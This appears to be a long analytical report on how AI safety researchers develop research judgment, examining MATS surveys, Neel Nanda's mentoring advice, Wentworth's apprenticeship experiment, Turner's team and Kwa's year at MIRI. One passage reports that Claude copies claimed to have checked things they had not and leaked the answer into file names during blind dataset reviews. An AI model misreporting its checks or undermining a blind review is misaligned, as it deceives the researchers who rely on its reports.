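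By the follow-up, about three quarters of participants had published their results as a paper, a blog post or code. Participants were evenly split on whether their output had fallen short of, met or exceeded their original goals. Most used the main program to explore and the extension to finish experiments and write, so even with more freedom, many were carrying out a project they had chosen earlier with a mentor's help. Finishing it shows persistence, technical skill and some judgment about which experiments a paper needs, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could choose the next project well. Repeating the winter taste question in the follow-up would at least have shown whether people still rated themselves the same after working with less supervision.

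### The alumni survey of 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. The 123 respondents came from all of its programs up to the eighth, which took place that summer. One of the 31 unsigned analyses in *MATS fellow selection* (2026) covers their replies. MATS used the collection, dated May 10, 2026, to review how it admits people.

When asked how MATS had made a difference to them, 32 respondents named increased research or technical skill, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from a mentor, and 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff. Six gave another answer. According to the written summary, however, connections and a stronger resume dominate, and alumni named skill less often than networking and credentials.

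Both readings come from the same counts. Skill is the most common single answer, but a stronger resume, connections and references together have 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. The summary is right about that group, but saying that connections and resume dominate the list is misleading because skill is at the top.

The counts add up to 126, more than the number of respondents, so at least some people chose more than one answer. Someone who chose resume, connections and reference would add three to the total for networking and credentials. That group's larger total therefore doesn't mean that more people benefited from it than from skill. The number of people who chose at least one answer in the group could be anywhere from 30 to 75, and at 30 it would be slightly smaller than the number who chose skill.

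The result also depends on how finely the survey divided each kind of benefit. It offered three answers about networking and credentials but only one about skill. If it had listed programming, designing experiments and choosing research questions separately, and the 32 people had chosen an average of two of these, skill would have had 64 mentions without anyone having learned more. In the 2024 survey, MATS had asked alumni how the program helped them when applying for jobs. Skill was again the most common reported answer, at 49%, compared with 38% for achievements that employers could easily recognize. That survey also put research and technical skill in one category.

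"Skill" in these surveys therefore covers more than research taste. Someone who learned to train models twice as fast would choose that answer, and so might someone who learned to abandon weak ideas sooner. The participant who learned so much software engineering from a mentor's collaborator gained a skill, but that alone wouldn't help them choose a research question. Even for technical skill, MATS may not be the best use of someone's time. One former machine learning engineer told MATS in 2024 that they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder.

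Improvements in judgment could also be hidden under other answers. One person in the 2024 survey said that researchers they had met through MATS had since asked them for comments on drafts and discussed future work with them. This had kept them close to the frontier of the field and given them better-developed views on many research agendas. In 2025, the same person might well have chosen "professional connections". The influence of mentors is even harder to identify. The results name them only as a source of references, which 21 people mentioned, and this shows how mentors helped people's careers but not what they taught them. Anyone who thought that a mentor's feedback had made them a better researcher would presumably have chosen skill. The role of research managers is slightly clearer, since the 13 mentions of one-to-one support from staff probably refer mostly to them, but the count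 doesn't show whether they helped with research decisions, job applications or something else.

Some respondents had also had little time to find out what they had learned. Of the 106 respondents in the analysis by cohort, 33 were in the summer 2025 program or its extension. They answered during that program or shortly after it, much as they would an exit survey. The other 73 had had longer to work without their original mentors.

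*MATS fellow selection* recommends treating the survey answers as an upper bound on the effect of MATS, because the survey was opt-in and favored engaged and successful alumni. This makes sense for employment, since people with good jobs in the field are probably more willing to report on their careers. It is less convincing for research judgment, because an alumnus may have become better at choosing projects without noticing, or may have noticed and still chosen "resume" because that was what got them the job.

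## Critique from a mentor, as reported by Neel Nanda and his trainees

The MATS surveys give little detail about how a mentor's criticism improves someone's judgment, but Neel Nanda explains how it could in the third part of *My Research Process*, which he published on May 1, 2025. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks as they compute. He has trained about 50 people through MATS, according to *Neel Nanda*, the program's profile of him for applicants.

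### What Nanda counts as taste

Nanda defines taste as the intuitions and judgment behind any research decision that has no obvious right answer. Choosing the problem is the most visible of these decisions. Later ones include whether to follow up a surprising result, which experiment would separate two explanations, and which finding a paper should lead with. His definition is close to the MATS definition and much wider than Chris Olah's.

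Nanda thinks good decisions draw on four things. The first is intuition, the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a dead end. The second is a conceptual framework, enough knowledge of models and techniques to explain that feeling or overrule it. The third is a picture of what the field needs. The fourth is conviction, which keeps researchers going through setbacks, but he warns that people generally become sure of their ideas long before their intuitions are accurate.

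Nanda also believes that judgment is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one kind of decision often helps with the rest. This matters a lot for short programs, where a mentor can correct many experiments but very few choices of problem. He gives no evidence for this claim, and he also observes that taste often carries over poorly from other fields. Both could be true if what carries over is mostly knowledge of how models work. Trainees who learned to spot a badly designed experiment would then also choose better experiments, but might be no better at telling whether a topic matters for safety.

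### Why feedback is scarce

Nanda says that talent matters but that taste is largely learned. He compares a newcomer's intuition to an untrained neural network, which performs badly at first and improves by seeing many varied examples. A researcher's examples are decisions whose results are known, and these accumulate slowly. An experiment can give a result within hours or days, but it can take months to find out whether a research idea was good.

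Someone who finishes an experiment every two working days gets 25 results in a ten-week program, but may learn only once whether they picked a good project. To get more out of each result, Nanda recommends writing down predictions, keeping a research log, and asking afterward whether the result came from luck, execution or judgment. He advises newcomers to work first on skills with quick feedback and to rely on mentors or established research directions for the larger choices.

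The comparison with a neural network explains why taste would take a long time to learn, but it isn't evidence that people learn it. People who had better judgment from the start would also look better after a few years, because they would have more successful projects behind them. Telling learned judgment from initial ability would require following the same people over time.

### What a mentor's judgments add

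Nanda says mentors perhaps do more than anything else to speed up learning research judgment. He compares doing research alone to slow reinforcement learning, in which a system has to act and then find out how well it did. A mentor supplies some of the answers early, as in supervised learning, where a system trains on examples that come with the correct answers. A trainee might need two years to try five project ideas, but a mentor can give an opinion on all five in an hour.

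Nanda recommends that before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the trainee guess what the mentor will say and why. If the mentor says something else, the trainee tries to find out what knowledge or principle led to the different answer. The trainee then repeats the mentor's argument in their own words and asks what is missing. Nanda says this last step is one of his most effective tactics for learning from people. Comparing reasons as well as answers exposes lucky guesses, which would otherwise look like good judgment.

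The mentor's answers are still predictions, and some will be wrong. Nanda says that experienced researchers are often excellent but not flawless, and that his own intuitive recommendations have "a decent hit rate", though he doesn't say how he checked this. Mentors also learned to choose projects from the same slow feedback, so their advice is probably least reliable on the large choices that trainees most need help with.

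According to MATS, Nanda has become more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability since mid-2024 and more optimistic about pragmatic uses of it, and he now does less basic science. Someone who trained with him in 2023 and learned to predict which projects he would favor was partly learning opinions he has since revised, perhaps for very good reasons. A habit such as looking for a simpler explanation of each result would still be useful.

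### Nanda's own development and his mentees'

Nanda describes how his research taste works now. Unexpected structure in a result excites him, and messy results put him off. When he likes a hypothesis but feels uneasy about it, he looks for the source of the unease and designs an experiment to test that weakness. When he writes, he gets impatient with any detail the reader doesn't need. He thanks Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, as co-author, so it would be unwise to read too much into the exact wording. He is describing how he uses good judgment, and says little here about how he acquired it.

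After graduating from Cambridge, Nanda did various research internships, including one with Filan, and then worked with Olah at Anthropic (Filan, 2023). Criticism from these people could well have shaped his judgment. However, in the essay he gives advice about mentors without describing any occasion when one of his own talked him out of an idea or changed how he chose the next one.

His claims about how other people learn are based more on his experience as a mentor. He often works with people who are too attached to flawed ideas at first and don't respond well to criticism, and he says that seeing some of their exciting ideas fail tends to help a lot. His account suggests that they learn more from the failure than from the mentor, who may have pointed out the same flaw weeks earlier to no effect. A mentor might still help by suggesting a quick test, so that the idea fails in two days instead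 of two months.

Nanda has seen enough trainees to notice patterns that someone describing only their own training could not. But he selected these people for their promise, and full-time practice could also explain any improvement he saw. He usually stops supervising them after a few months to a year, before most of the projects they choose on their own have had time to succeed or fail.

### The training phase in winter 2023-24

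Most MATS mentors choose participants directly from applications. Nanda first admits a larger group to a remote training phase, which ran from November 20 to December 22 in winter 2023-24. Rocket and colleagues report that he accepted 30 people, and ten of them continued to the main program in Berkeley. Another 14 attended as auditors, knowing they could not continue.

Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and at most 16, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and to show him the result. The people he accepted had already shown some research judgment, so those who did well in his program were not typical beginners.

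For the first three weeks, trainees watched Nanda do research live, brainstormed open problems with him and attended his lectures on the main techniques. Reading groups covered four papers, and discussion groups discussed questions like whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. Trainees also worked on research challenges together and did a lot of pair programming. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint, with each pair doing its own project. Nanda chose whom to accept mainly based on the sprint, and the successful pairs kept working on their sprint projects in Berkeley.

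The sprint gave trainees a full set of research decisions to make and a result within two weeks, which fits Nanda's advice to start with fast feedback. But it was also an entrance exam, so pairs who were confused about their results had a reason to hide their confusion from Nanda, who could have helped them with it.

Trainees probably got fairly little individual criticism from Nanda in the training phase. In his 2025 call for applicants, he offered each pair in the main program an hour and a half a week. Giving the same to 15 pairs during the sprint would have taken more than 22 hours a week. Much of the feedback presumably came in group sessions or from a trainee's partner, so even a large improvement over the five weeks would be weak evidence of what one-to-one critique does.

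The winter retrospective has no participant ratings of the training phase. The high scores it reports for MATS and its mentors are for the main program, which two thirds of Nanda's 30 trainees did not enter. Rocket and colleagues argue that the training phase was probably worthwhile even for people who did not continue, because so many chose to audit it and past trainees had praised it. Fifteen people also took part without a stipend because MATS could not afford to pay them.

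This shows that people expected the training to be useful, since they signed up before experiencing it. Auditors were allowed to do the sprint, but as far as MATS knew, none completed it. They wanted the lectures and discussions, or at least had time for them, but skipped the part where they would have had to choose and defend their own project.

In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, the 2025 call for applicants, Nanda says that the median participant considers the five-week phase worth 1.5 to 2.5 times what they would otherwise have done with the time. Most participants don't get into the main program, so unless those people rarely answered, this figure can't reflect only the enthusiasm of those who got in.

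This result is a good sign for the training phase, but like the MATS ratings it covers much more than judgment. It also depends on what each person would have done otherwise, since someone who would have studied the same papers alone is making a very different comparison from someone who would have stayed in an unrelated job. Nanda was recruiting when he published it, and he does not say how many people answered. He has kept the format. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced another five-week phase for about 32 people in February and March 2026.

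### What two former trainees credited

The two testimonials in the winter retrospective are from earlier rounds of Nanda's training. Itamar Pres took part in summer 2023 and wrote his testimonial almost a year later. He appreciated "the paper critiques, research walkthroughs, and feedback on my own intuitions", and said the experience had made him more confident in his intuitions, mathematical ability and experimental design. He said it had also sharpened his skepticism, which doesn't usually go together with greater confidence.

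Only the feedback on his intuitions clearly criticized his own judgment. The walkthroughs let him watch someone else make decisions. Paper critiques can teach people to find flaws in published work, which Nanda considers valuable because newcomers tend to assume that everything in a paper was done for a good reason. But people often find flaws more easily in a stranger's experiment than in their own.

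Pres could have become both more confident and more skeptical if he got better at telling good ideas from bad ones. Suppose a researcher used to give each of ten ideas a 60% chance of working, and six worked. After training, she gives five new ideas an 80% chance and another five a 40% chance. If four of the first five and two of the second five work, her judgment has improved. If three in each group work, she can't tell good ideas from bad any better than before, although she might describe the change exactly as Pres did.

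His statement doesn't show which of these happened to him. Nanda's warning that conviction comes before accuracy is a reason to discount the confidence. The added skepticism is more encouraging, and an anonymous participant in that summer's exit survey reported something similar. But Pres also followed the field closely after the program, so by the time he wrote, a year of reading could have contributed to the change he credited to five weeks of training.

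Jay Bailey took part in the training in winter 2022-23, but Nanda did not select him for the in-person phase. Bailey still found it a great way to test whether he wanted to pursue mechanistic interpretability in the long term, and said it had firmed up his plans for contributing to alignment. This is believable, since people can learn a lot about whether they like the work from a month of doing it. Choosing a field is an important decision, but the training could have helped Bailey with it without improving how he chose experiments. He does not mention criticism from Nanda.

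Bailey's account is more credible because he praised a program that had turned him down. Pres probably did not continue either, since MATS quotes him to show that the training was worthwhile for people who didn't. If so, he was one of the nine people that summer's exit survey missed. But Bailey says Nanda expects the demanding environment not to work for everyone, and MATS quotes nobody who regretted taking part.

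Neither of them names a mistake that Nanda corrected, though MATS cut part of Pres's statement, and the missing part may have contained an example. It is also hard to find an interview or post from 2025 or 2026 in which a former trainee describes a specific correction by Nanda and what they did differently afterward. Nanda has about 50 alumni, so such an account may well exist, but the public evidence for his critique currently consists of his own explanation and general praise.

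A specific account could be short. Suppose a trainee can use a model's internal activity to tell whether a statement is true, with 94% accuracy, and wants to spend a month on this. Her mentor asks how well she could do by checking each statement for words like "not", and she finds that this gets 91%. She could then write that on her next project, with a different supervisor, she tried a crude method on the first day and dropped her idea by the second. Readers would know what she had learned and that she had used it without being told. She might eventually have learned the same thing from a colleague or a reviewer, but probably after spending the month.

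## Working beside one mentor, as reported by apprentices of John Wentworth and Alex Turner

In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth took on an apprentice to test his ideas about how people learn to do research. He described the plan in *The Apprentice Experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where many alignment researchers publish. In September 2022 he added a comment about what he would have done differently. The comment gives only the mentor's side, but it is unusually informative because the public accounts of Nanda's training don't describe what went wrong for anyone.

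### A plan to train one person

The apprentice, Aysajan, taught at a business school in Canada and had a doctorate in operations research, the mathematics of decisions such as scheduling. In *Personal Advice/Request*, also on LessWrong, he had offered to work for free for anyone who would teach him machine learning through original research. His interests included alignment, reinforcement learning, and applications in health care and finance.

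Wentworth wanted to teach a broader skill, making progress on problems that no field yet understands. He thought that such problems have a lot in common, so practice on one should help with the others. Alignment seemed to him a difficult area to practice in, and he planned for Aysajan to spend a few months mostly on other subjects. He and Aysajan may therefore have judged success differently. If Aysajan had become good at training neural networks but no better at tackling unfamiliar problems, he would have got much of what he asked for, but Wentworth would probably have been disappointed.

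Part of Wentworth's case for an apprenticeship was that employers can't easily find people with many skills. If one applicant in ten has each of four skills, and the skills are independent, only one in 10,000 has all four. But a person can learn all four in two years if each takes six months and learning one doesn't make another harder. The argument assumes that people can learn these skills, which was what Wentworth wanted to find out.

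He also believed that much of what good researchers know is "illegible", meaning they can't easily explain it and may no longer notice using it. He expected people to learn such skills from one another through demonstration, practice and feedback, ideally every day. He understood the research to show that one-to-one tutoring works about two standard deviations better than anything else in education, which would put the average tutored student ahead of about 98% of the others. But Aysajan's choice of research problem couldn't be marked against known answers, as schoolwork can.

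Wentworth had originally meant to choose an apprentice at random from people with basic technical skills and a compatible personality, because success with an exceptional person would be weak evidence that the training worked. Then Aysajan published a post asking to be an apprentice. Wentworth conceded that asking publicly takes a boldness that other people may not have. One commenter had trained an apprentice in another field who became world-class, but had selected that person more strictly.

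Wentworth decided not to measure any outcomes because he expected the result to be "quite obvious" if the project went as well as he hoped. This makes sense for a spectacular success, but without measurements, a modest improvement would be very hard to tell from no improvement.

### What the pair did and what Wentworth concluded

Aysajan's first exercise concerned Cox's theorem, which derives Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, from a few basic assumptions. He looked for systems other than probability that satisfy the same assumptions and wrote up what he found. He was also going to read Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and every course description in the MIT or Caltech catalog. Aysajan and his mentor spent a few days on writing exercises and a couple more discussing how to model a change in India's farm subsidies, a topic from Aysajan's own research. To find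 hard problems, they also did exercises such as listing the science-fiction technologies he would like to have. He was to settle on 10 to 20 problems, which would then determine his projects.

By September 2022, Wentworth thought that the central part of the plan, a cycle of practice on hard problems, had never really started. He partly blamed himself for giving Aysajan so much freedom over what to work on. They had spent a lot of time early on choosing problems, and Wentworth now thought he should have assigned the first ones and let Aysajan choose later. Nanda likewise advises newcomers to rely on a mentor for the larger choices at first. Newcomers who want to develop research taste would then put off making those choices themselves, though making them is what most people mean by the term.

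Wentworth also regretted covering technical material before teaching Aysajan to keep a typical example in mind while reading or hearing something abstract. He did not realize "until pretty late" how important this habit was or that Aysajan lacked it. He now believed that people get much more out of technical study when they have this habit.

Wentworth doesn't say in his comment whether Aysajan became a better researcher, and Aysajan does not appear to have published his own assessment. The best evidence is for a change in Wentworth's judgment about teaching. He named specific decisions he would now make differently, and he had already acted on some of the lessons. In *MATS Models*, his July 2022 post on the training he was giving at MATS, he included exercises he had tried with Aysajan, which made up about half of the total. He designed many of the others to address difficulties he had noticed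 in their work together.

Because the practice never got going, the experiment provides little evidence about what a well-run apprenticeship could do. It also involved only one mentor and one apprentice. Another LessWrong writer copied the idea and called the result a disaster for themselves and most of their apprentices. That post is partly a joke, but it suggests that Wentworth's difficulties were not unusual.

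### Catching mistakes as they happen

When a reader asked about his teaching methods, Wentworth separated what a mentor can speed up from what people can learn almost only from a mentor. He put finding and fixing mistakes mostly in the first group. A textbook can warn against the most common mistakes, but the reader still has to recognize one while making it. A mentor can point it out at that moment and suggest another direction, saving the trainee a lot of time.

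Suppose a trainee finds that a language model trained on polite replies refuses more harmful requests than one trained on blunt replies. She hasn't noticed that the polite replies also include more refusals. She may have read a chapter on confounding, the problem of two causes that vary together, without seeing that it applies to her dataset. A mentor who looks at the data could point this out in a minute, possibly before she spends two weeks trying to explain the result.

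But Wentworth argued that trainees also need to explore and learn to recognize failures on their own, or they will depend on the mentor's guidance. If the mentor names the problem immediately, the trainee's experiment improves, but she gets little practice at finding such problems herself. Wentworth's compromise was to ask questions where possible, step in before the trainee has been stuck for too long, and then explain the general pattern behind the mistake. Here the mentor might ask what else differs between the two sets of replies. Once she has found the refusals, he could suggest asking the same question about every comparison she makes.

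This is a reasonable account of how correction could improve judgment as well as the current project, but Wentworth offered no evidence for the right balance. His experience with Aysajan gives some reason to think that too much freedom can also be a problem. A mentor has little to correct if the trainee hasn't got far enough into a problem to make an informative mistake.

Wentworth thought that demonstration was the main way to teach illegible skills. The mentor does the task, the trainee tries it, and the trainee hopefully picks up the difference even if neither can describe it. He took a somewhat different view in *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* (2022), where he proposed that much expertise consists of keeping track of extra information that an observer can't see, such as a programmer's running estimate of how long the code will take.

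Wentworth's main example is the physicist Richard Feynman. As mathematicians stated the conditions of a theorem, Feynman imagined an object that met each one. If the conclusion was false for that object, he told them the theorem was wrong. A student in the room would see Feynman catch the error but not the object he had imagined. Wentworth therefore suggested asking a mentor, "what are you tracking in your head?" He thought people can usually answer this quite well, and said he would not try very hard to defend the wider theory. If he is right, an apprentice who watches silently could spend months beside an expert and miss the most useful part.

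### Wentworth's training for groups

Wentworth also came to think that full-time work and small teams matter a lot. He found that about three people working on the same problems in one room were far more focused than people in other arrangements, for the same amount of attention from him. His teams at MATS in summer 2022 had a theorist, an experimentalist and a third person who helped the others explain their ideas and wrote them up. Anyone who improved while on such a team could have learned from two teammates as well as from Wentworth.

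In one of Wentworth's exercises, a trainee reads the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field and stops after each sentence to think of a concrete example, while a partner keeps complaining that the example is too vague. Participants told Wentworth that they got a lot of value from doing each exercise once, but he wrote in *MATS Models* that he didn't know whether the exercises had any lasting effect on skills or how often people should repeat them.

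Rohan, a participant in a later round, described it in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. For six weeks in late 2022, the group met online four times a week, usually for about an hour. Rohan found the whole program very good, but his comments on individual exercises vary a lot. He got little out of imagining new measuring tools for alignment, and did not get far in two sessions on a difficult experiment with a small neural network. He took this as a sign that he might need to improve at experiments, and concluded that he preferred theory and writing for now. What he learned about himself could help him choose projects that suit him.

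In the last week, participants presented their plans and Wentworth gave feedback. Rohan enjoyed this but thought that most of the value came from interesting things Wentworth happened to say, and that people could get the same value from reading his posts. Rohan also thought the session would have helped him more if his plan had been more concrete.

Another exercise better shows what a mentor can notice. Wentworth asked participants to turn an intuitive idea into a mathematical conjecture and then prove it. Rohan found this exciting but couldn't quickly think of a suitable statement, so he used one that didn't make much sense. In a comment on Rohan's post, Wentworth explained that many participants had the same problem because they defined a concept precisely but never claimed anything about it. For instance, a definition of the boundary around a living thing becomes a conjecture only when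 someone says what else must be true of anything that fits it. Rohan had noticed that the task was hard, but Wentworth could identify the missing step because he had watched a whole group get stuck there. He posted this explanation after the training, so participants did the exercise without it. He blamed his own instructions, which he had based on earlier workshops with people who needed different help.

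### A participant in Turner's team in 2026

Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic mentored the participant whose essay about the January to March 2026 cohort described days lost to doomed experiments. Each Thursday, the participant and a teammate had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week. These meetings took less than 12 hours over the program, or at most 2% of the participant's working time, assuming a 50-hour week, which is low by the participant's account. The mentors also answered messages when they were free, and the team had lunch, hiked and exercised together.

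A mentor who meets a trainee once a week usually can't catch mistakes as they happen. If the author set up a flawed experiment on a Friday, the mentors might not see it for six days. The author advises answering a mentor's messages quickly, probably because midweek feedback can keep the rest of the week from being wasted.

Much of the essay is advice about habits. The author recommends keeping all the weekly slides in one file, so that earlier results are at hand in the meeting. The slides should also include examples of the prompts and training data, which make it easier for mentors to spot a problem like the extra refusals. The author also recommends keeping a log of mistakes, but out of regret rather than from having seen it work. Repeated mistakes meant rerunning some otherwise sound experiments, though the author doubts that they did much harm.

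The essay contains fewer claims that the author's judgment changed. In one, the author says they learned from Turner and Cloud that they could be much faster and more ambitious, despite already thinking of themselves as both. This is at least partly a change in standards, which could make someone rate their earlier work lower without improving their later decisions. Speed can still help people learn. At first the author ran eight-hour experiments overnight on two GPUs, then realized that 32 GPUs could do the same work in half an hour. Both use 16 GPU-hours, but with the faster method the author could see the result and choose another experiment the same morning. The author doesn't credit the mentors with this idea, and attributes it to realizing that MATS was paying for the computing power.

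The most specific changes came from failures. The author tried supervising four experiments at once, run by copies of the AI model Claude, and all four had serious logical flaws. After this happened a few times, the author settled on two at a time. The author also learned not to accept Claude's word that it had checked something. When asked for a blind review of a dataset, Claude often gave the file a name that included the behavior the reviewer was supposed to guess. Both changes concern how much to trust a result, which is part of research judgment. The author doesn't say who found the flaws, so the mentors may have contributed more than the essay suggests.

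The author wrote the essay within a few months of the program, during the extension, and still had to look for a job, so a mentor's reference still mattered. The author's impressions of other people may also be unreliable. The essay first said that most participants worked 10 to 12 hours a day, but most of those the author later asked disagreed. The impression that other teams spent at most two weeks choosing a project could also be wrong.

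### Testimonials from Turner's team

On the recruitment page where they publish the testimonials, Turner and Cloud tell applicants that the team gets some of the most mentor time in MATS. Turner meets each participant for about 45 minutes a week, and there is also a team lunch and occasional meetings with Cloud. The median MATS mentor in winter 2023-24 spent two hours a week communicating with each participant, so Turner's regular meeting is not especially long. Any unusual amount of mentor time must come mostly from the lunches and other informal contact.

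Ariana Azarbal, a summer 2025 participant, says she learned to form her own opinions about alignment, turn them into concrete hypotheses and test these with experiments. This is close to a description of research judgment, and she credits her progress to consistently thoughtful guidance from both mentors. A participant from an earlier cohort learned "how to make progress when everyone in the room is uncertain". They could well have learned this by watching mentors work on a question the mentors couldn't answer either, which readers rarely see in a finished paper. Neither participant describes a decision they made differently as a result.

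Several others mention encouragement. One valued a calm atmosphere where it felt easy to have many ideas and change direction often. Another said that Cloud took their ideas seriously, and a third said that Turner encouraged them to take their own ideas seriously. People who feel safe dropping an idea may drop it sooner and be more willing to show a mentor a failing project. But encouragement could also keep someone attached to a bad idea, and a page of testimonials is unlikely to include anyone who had that experience.

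### Watching and being corrected

The three longer accounts differ in who wrote them and in how much contact they describe.

| | Aysajan and Wentworth | Rohan and Wentworth | The 2026 participant, Turner and Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | One-to-one, planned for a few months | Four group workshops a week for six weeks | Just under an hour a week, plus messages and team activities |
| Mentor's own research | The listed activities don't include watching it | Mostly discussed through Wentworth's posts and answers | Rarely described |
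| Author of the account | Wentworth | Rohan, with a reply by Wentworth | The participant |
| Time of writing | More than a year after the start | Apparently soon after the training | Within a few months |

None of the three trainees seems to have spent much time watching a mentor do research. Demonstration was central to Wentworth's plan, but in the activities he lists, Aysajan is either doing an exercise or talking with him. In Turner's team, the participants presented and the mentors responded. These accounts are therefore mostly evidence about correction and conversation, rather than about watching an expert work, which people often praise as a benefit of apprenticeship.

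Wentworth considers it essential to think of typical examples and presumably did so in front of Aysajan, who lacked the habit until late in the apprenticeship. Watching him was apparently not enough for Aysajan to pick it up, at least with the amount of contact they had. Wentworth had to notice the gap before he could teach the habit directly, and he later turned it into an exercise that people can do with a partner, without a mentor.

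His other exercises show where correction from an expert matters more. When trainees estimate how long a program will take to run, they can check the answer by running it. They have no similar way to check their work when they design an experiment to reveal many things about a system instead of answering one yes-or-no question. Wentworth admitted that this exercise depended heavily on his feedback and that he still needed to explain it better. Trainees may have needed his feedback because he could recognize a good design but had not yet managed to write down how.

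The clearest report of learning by watching is about attitude. The 2026 participant noticed that many people at MATS, especially the mentors from Anthropic, worked extremely hard and had lost interest in almost everything else. The participant called this "war mode", admired it and seems to have picked some of it up. A reader replied that anyone who stays in this state too long may find it hard to judge whether the work is worth doing. If so, picking up a mentor's attitude can make people more productive but worsen their research judgment.

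Mentors could fairly easily separate the effect of watching from the effect of being corrected by changing the order of a lesson. A trainee could design an experiment, watch the mentor design one for the same question, and then design another for a new question, all before the mentor comments on the trainee's work. Any improvement in the trainee's second design would come from watching or from practice. Wentworth mentioned that the trainee can try a task either before or after the demonstration, but he did not report comparing the two orders.

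## Failed projects in the accounts of Thomas Kwa and Alex Turner

Nanda finds that people who don't respond well to criticism often learn from seeing an exciting idea fail. Thomas Kwa and Alex Turner have both given detailed accounts of research they wish they had stopped sooner. Kwa spent a year on a project that produced very little. Turner spent about four years on research that won recognition, but came to think most of it would not help much with alignment. He wrote his account in 2022, before he became a mentor at MATS.

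### A year at MIRI

Kwa worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical alignment research, from September 2022 to September 2023. He worked full-time until March and quarter-time after that. He described the year in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue with two interviewers, who are cited here by their usernames.

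Kwa joined the team because Vivek Hebbar impressed him, and he hoped that Hebbar's collaboration with Nate Soares, a senior MIRI researcher, would have a small chance of a very large benefit. The team eventually had six members. It began by studying how various alignment proposals would fail in a "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Later it tried to understand how an idealized goal-seeking system would think.

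Soares wanted to teach the team "deconfusion", which means making a vague question clear enough to work on. One way to do this is to find two conflicting intuitions, such as "this must be possible" and "this can't be possible", and work through examples and proofs until they no longer conflict.

Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, gave an example from the team's work. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. An agent that wants diamonds, for instance, should still want the same things after it learns chemistry. The team tried giving the agent a Bayes net, a map of how variables affect each other, because the agent could replace one part with a more detailed version and leave the goal alone. Peter Barnett, another member, noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing that required the agent to predict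 its own future planning, which led to further problems. Gillen better understood afterward why earlier researchers had worked on these problems, but he said the team's insights were not new to other people.

For most of the year, the team repeatedly examined a problem, decided it was too hard or not what they wanted, and dropped it after a few days to a few months. Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Apart from Barnett, who had a master's degree in physics, nobody on the team had more than a year and a half of research experience. Kwa also said the team learned to voice less disagreement because Soares became visibly distressed when he thought they had misunderstood something.

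Soares met with the team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. If he met with them on five days that week, he averaged more than three hours a week, a fair amount for a mentor. But if the team went in a wrong direction just after he left, it could continue for five weeks before he noticed. Kwa would have preferred a short weekly meeting, but Soares said that would be a greater burden on him.

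Soares also kept most of his ideas from the team because he worried that they could help people build more capable AI systems. The team was cautious about sharing its work for the same reason, so it heard less outside criticism. When the team finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists to make easy discoveries likely.

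One conversation therefore gave Kwa a reason to stop that months of failed attempts had not. He felt the team had learned very little from the directions it abandoned, which makes sense for such vague problems. An experiment that contradicts a clear prediction shows the researcher that something behind the prediction was wrong, but when a theoretical idea goes nowhere after three weeks, the problem could be impossible or the team could be one step from solving it.

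### What Kwa concluded

Kwa had heard that research experience matters, but said that he now believed it "in my heart". He planned to look for projects with better feedback, ideally with people who had a relevant doctorate or two papers at top machine learning conferences. He wanted clearly defined problems that he could solve. He also thought that people who want to improve at a skill should choose problems on which they succeed at least half the time, and the team's problems had been much harder.

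Kwa felt that he understood alignment much better than he had a year earlier, but he called the field's growing number of concrete research directions a "huge confounder". In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he said it was unclear how much of his progress to credit to Soares's way of thinking. Few trainees in the other accounts mention another possible cause of their own improvement.

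Kwa also became less confident that Soares's approach was useful. He put the chance at 15%, and said he would previously have put it at 45%. The team had worried that the approach would spread to AI companies and speed up their work, which could happen only if it was useful. If it was, Kwa gave it a 15% to 50% chance of spreading, depending on how freely the team talked about it. Multiplying the two chances gives a risk of roughly 2% to 8%, a third of what his earlier estimate would give.

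These figures are very rough, as Kwa said, and he appears to have reconstructed the 45% afterward. Someone who knows that a project produced little may overestimate or underestimate how promising it seemed beforehand. A number written down in September 2022 would have been much better evidence of how far his opinion had moved.

### How his colleagues described the same months

After Kwa had given his account, Gillen, Barnett and Hebbar added theirs to the dialogue.

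| | Kwa | Gillen | Barnett | Hebbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the team | From the start, quarter-time after March | From May 2023 | From the start | From the start |
| View of the results | Underwhelming | A failure at solving any part of alignment | Disappointing | Somewhat excited about a direction he began in late June |
| View of the vague problems | A main reason the project failed | Making them concrete was the skill to learn | Worth much less if MIRI's view of alignment is wrong | Concrete enough to work on |
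| What he gained | Thinks more concretely about how minds work | Learned more in six months than at any other time | Can better see why alignment proposals fail | A research direction he would not have found without Soares |
| Plans | Clearer problems with better feedback | Practice on similar problems, then two open questions | Work out what he believes, perhaps move to communication or politics | The same direction |

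Nobody claimed that the project had achieved much by September 2023. Kwa, Gillen and Barnett all described communication problems with Soares, which makes it more likely that the problems were real and not just one person's frustration. Gillen estimated that these problems had roughly halved the project's speed. All three also said they had learned something.

Kwa and Gillen disagreed about what to learn from the experience. Kwa saw the shortage of concrete problems as a reason to leave this kind of research and move toward clearer problems. Gillen found that complaint odd, because turning confusion into concrete problems was a large part of what they were there to practice. He thought the team had done this successfully quite a few times, and the difficulty led him toward more practice on vague problems.

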